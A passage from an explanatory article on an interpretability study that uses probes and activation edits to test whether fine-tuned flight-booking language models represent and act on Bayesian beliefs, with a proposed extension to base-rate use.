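All these tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. With open weights, researchers can also examine the numbers the model calculates in between. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, from October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examine these numbers in two flight-booking models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, one on an ideal Bayesian assistant's guesses and the other on the true answers. They ask whether a model acts like a Bayesian, represents the right beliefs, acts on those beliefs and turns them into a choice correctly.

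Most of the results are for versions of Gemma 2 9B. By the fifth round of the game, the model trained on Bayesian guesses recommended the same flight as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers. The original model was close to chance (one in three). When the Bayesian-trained model chose differently from the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on true answers gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were less Bayesian.

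Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the models represented the right beliefs. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that estimates a quantity from the activity in one layer of a model. These probes mainly estimated the prior for the fifth round, which is what an ideal assistant would believe about the user's tastes after four rounds. Until about layer 15 of 42, they did no better than assuming that every taste was equally likely. They became much more accurate between layers 15 and 25. Their error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell to 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the other trained model, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for equal probabilities. The probes recovered almost no information about the prior from the original model.

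A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, just as a rationale can include a base rate that has no effect on the answer. So the researchers changed the model's belief about the user and looked at what it recommended. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the user strongly preferred, say, short flights. They blended this average into the model's activity during a different conversation, across eight layers and 33 words or parts of words. If the model acts on its prior, it should now recommend what the ideal assistant would recommend to someone who prefers short flights.

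The score averaged how often the model switched to the right flight when the new belief called for a switch and how often it kept its choice when the belief didn't. A model that never switched would score 0.50. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77. The score of the model trained on true answers is reported as 0.52 in the main text and 0.54 in the detailed results, so changing its belief had almost no useful effect. Blending in a random pattern of the same size barely changed the Bayesian-trained model's answers, so the disturbance alone can't explain its score.

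Probes could still read the prior in the last layers of the Bayesian-trained model, but changing it there no longer had a useful effect on the recommendation. A study that used only probes would have missed this lack of effect.

When the change of belief didn't lead the model to recommend the right flight, the model had usually kept its old recommendation. It switched in 66% of the cases that required the smallest changes of belief and in 88% of those that required the largest. When it switched, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time in both groups. A model that partly neglected its prior would behave like this, but so would one that fully used a prior that the edit had only partly replaced.

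The researchers also swapped the two models' beliefs. The Bayesian-trained model's beliefs raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the other model's beliefs lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore helped but didn't close the gap, so the models must also have differed in how they used their beliefs.

To study that step, Tsvilodub and colleagues read each model's beliefs with the probes and used the ideal assistant's formula to choose a flight based on those beliefs. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the other model. The Bayesian-trained model's own recommendations had used nearly all of the beliefs that the probes could find, while the other model's recommendations had left out useful information about the user. That omission is the closest result in the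 study to neglect of a prior.

### What the flight study can tell us about base rates

The prior in this study is what the model has learned about one user from four earlier choices, not a base rate in the ordinary sense. A model could recall those choices well and still not use a statistic in the prompt.

The results also vary between models. Changing the prior had a smaller effect in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in one of Qwen 2.5 7B, even though the probes could read the prior in both. With Qwen, reading the beliefs and applying the formula improved the Bayesian-trained model by 7 points and the other by 6, so the two no longer differed in how well they used their beliefs. All three models are small, and much larger reasoning models may work quite differently.

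Some of the contrast with Gemma could come from the method. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and the number of words to edit based on what worked for the Bayesian-trained model. The other model might store its beliefs elsewhere, so the same edit could have little effect even if the model used them. The probes are also linear, so they could miss beliefs that a model stores in a more complicated form.

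The same technique could test whether a model uses a stated base rate. A researcher could run an open model on the boiler problem with a rate of 5% and again with a rate of 20%, then copy the second run's activity at the words stating the rate into the first run. If the copied activity carries the base rate and the model uses it, the answer should rise from 14% towards 43%. Copying one layer at a time would show at which layer the activity at those words stops affecting the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning, the researcher would also have to check whether the new rate appears in the text, since the model could use the rate by writing it down and reading it back.

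Only people with access to a model's weights can do this. Almost no one outside the companies that built the strongest models of late 2026 has that access, so outside researchers will have to test those models mainly by changing the prompt.
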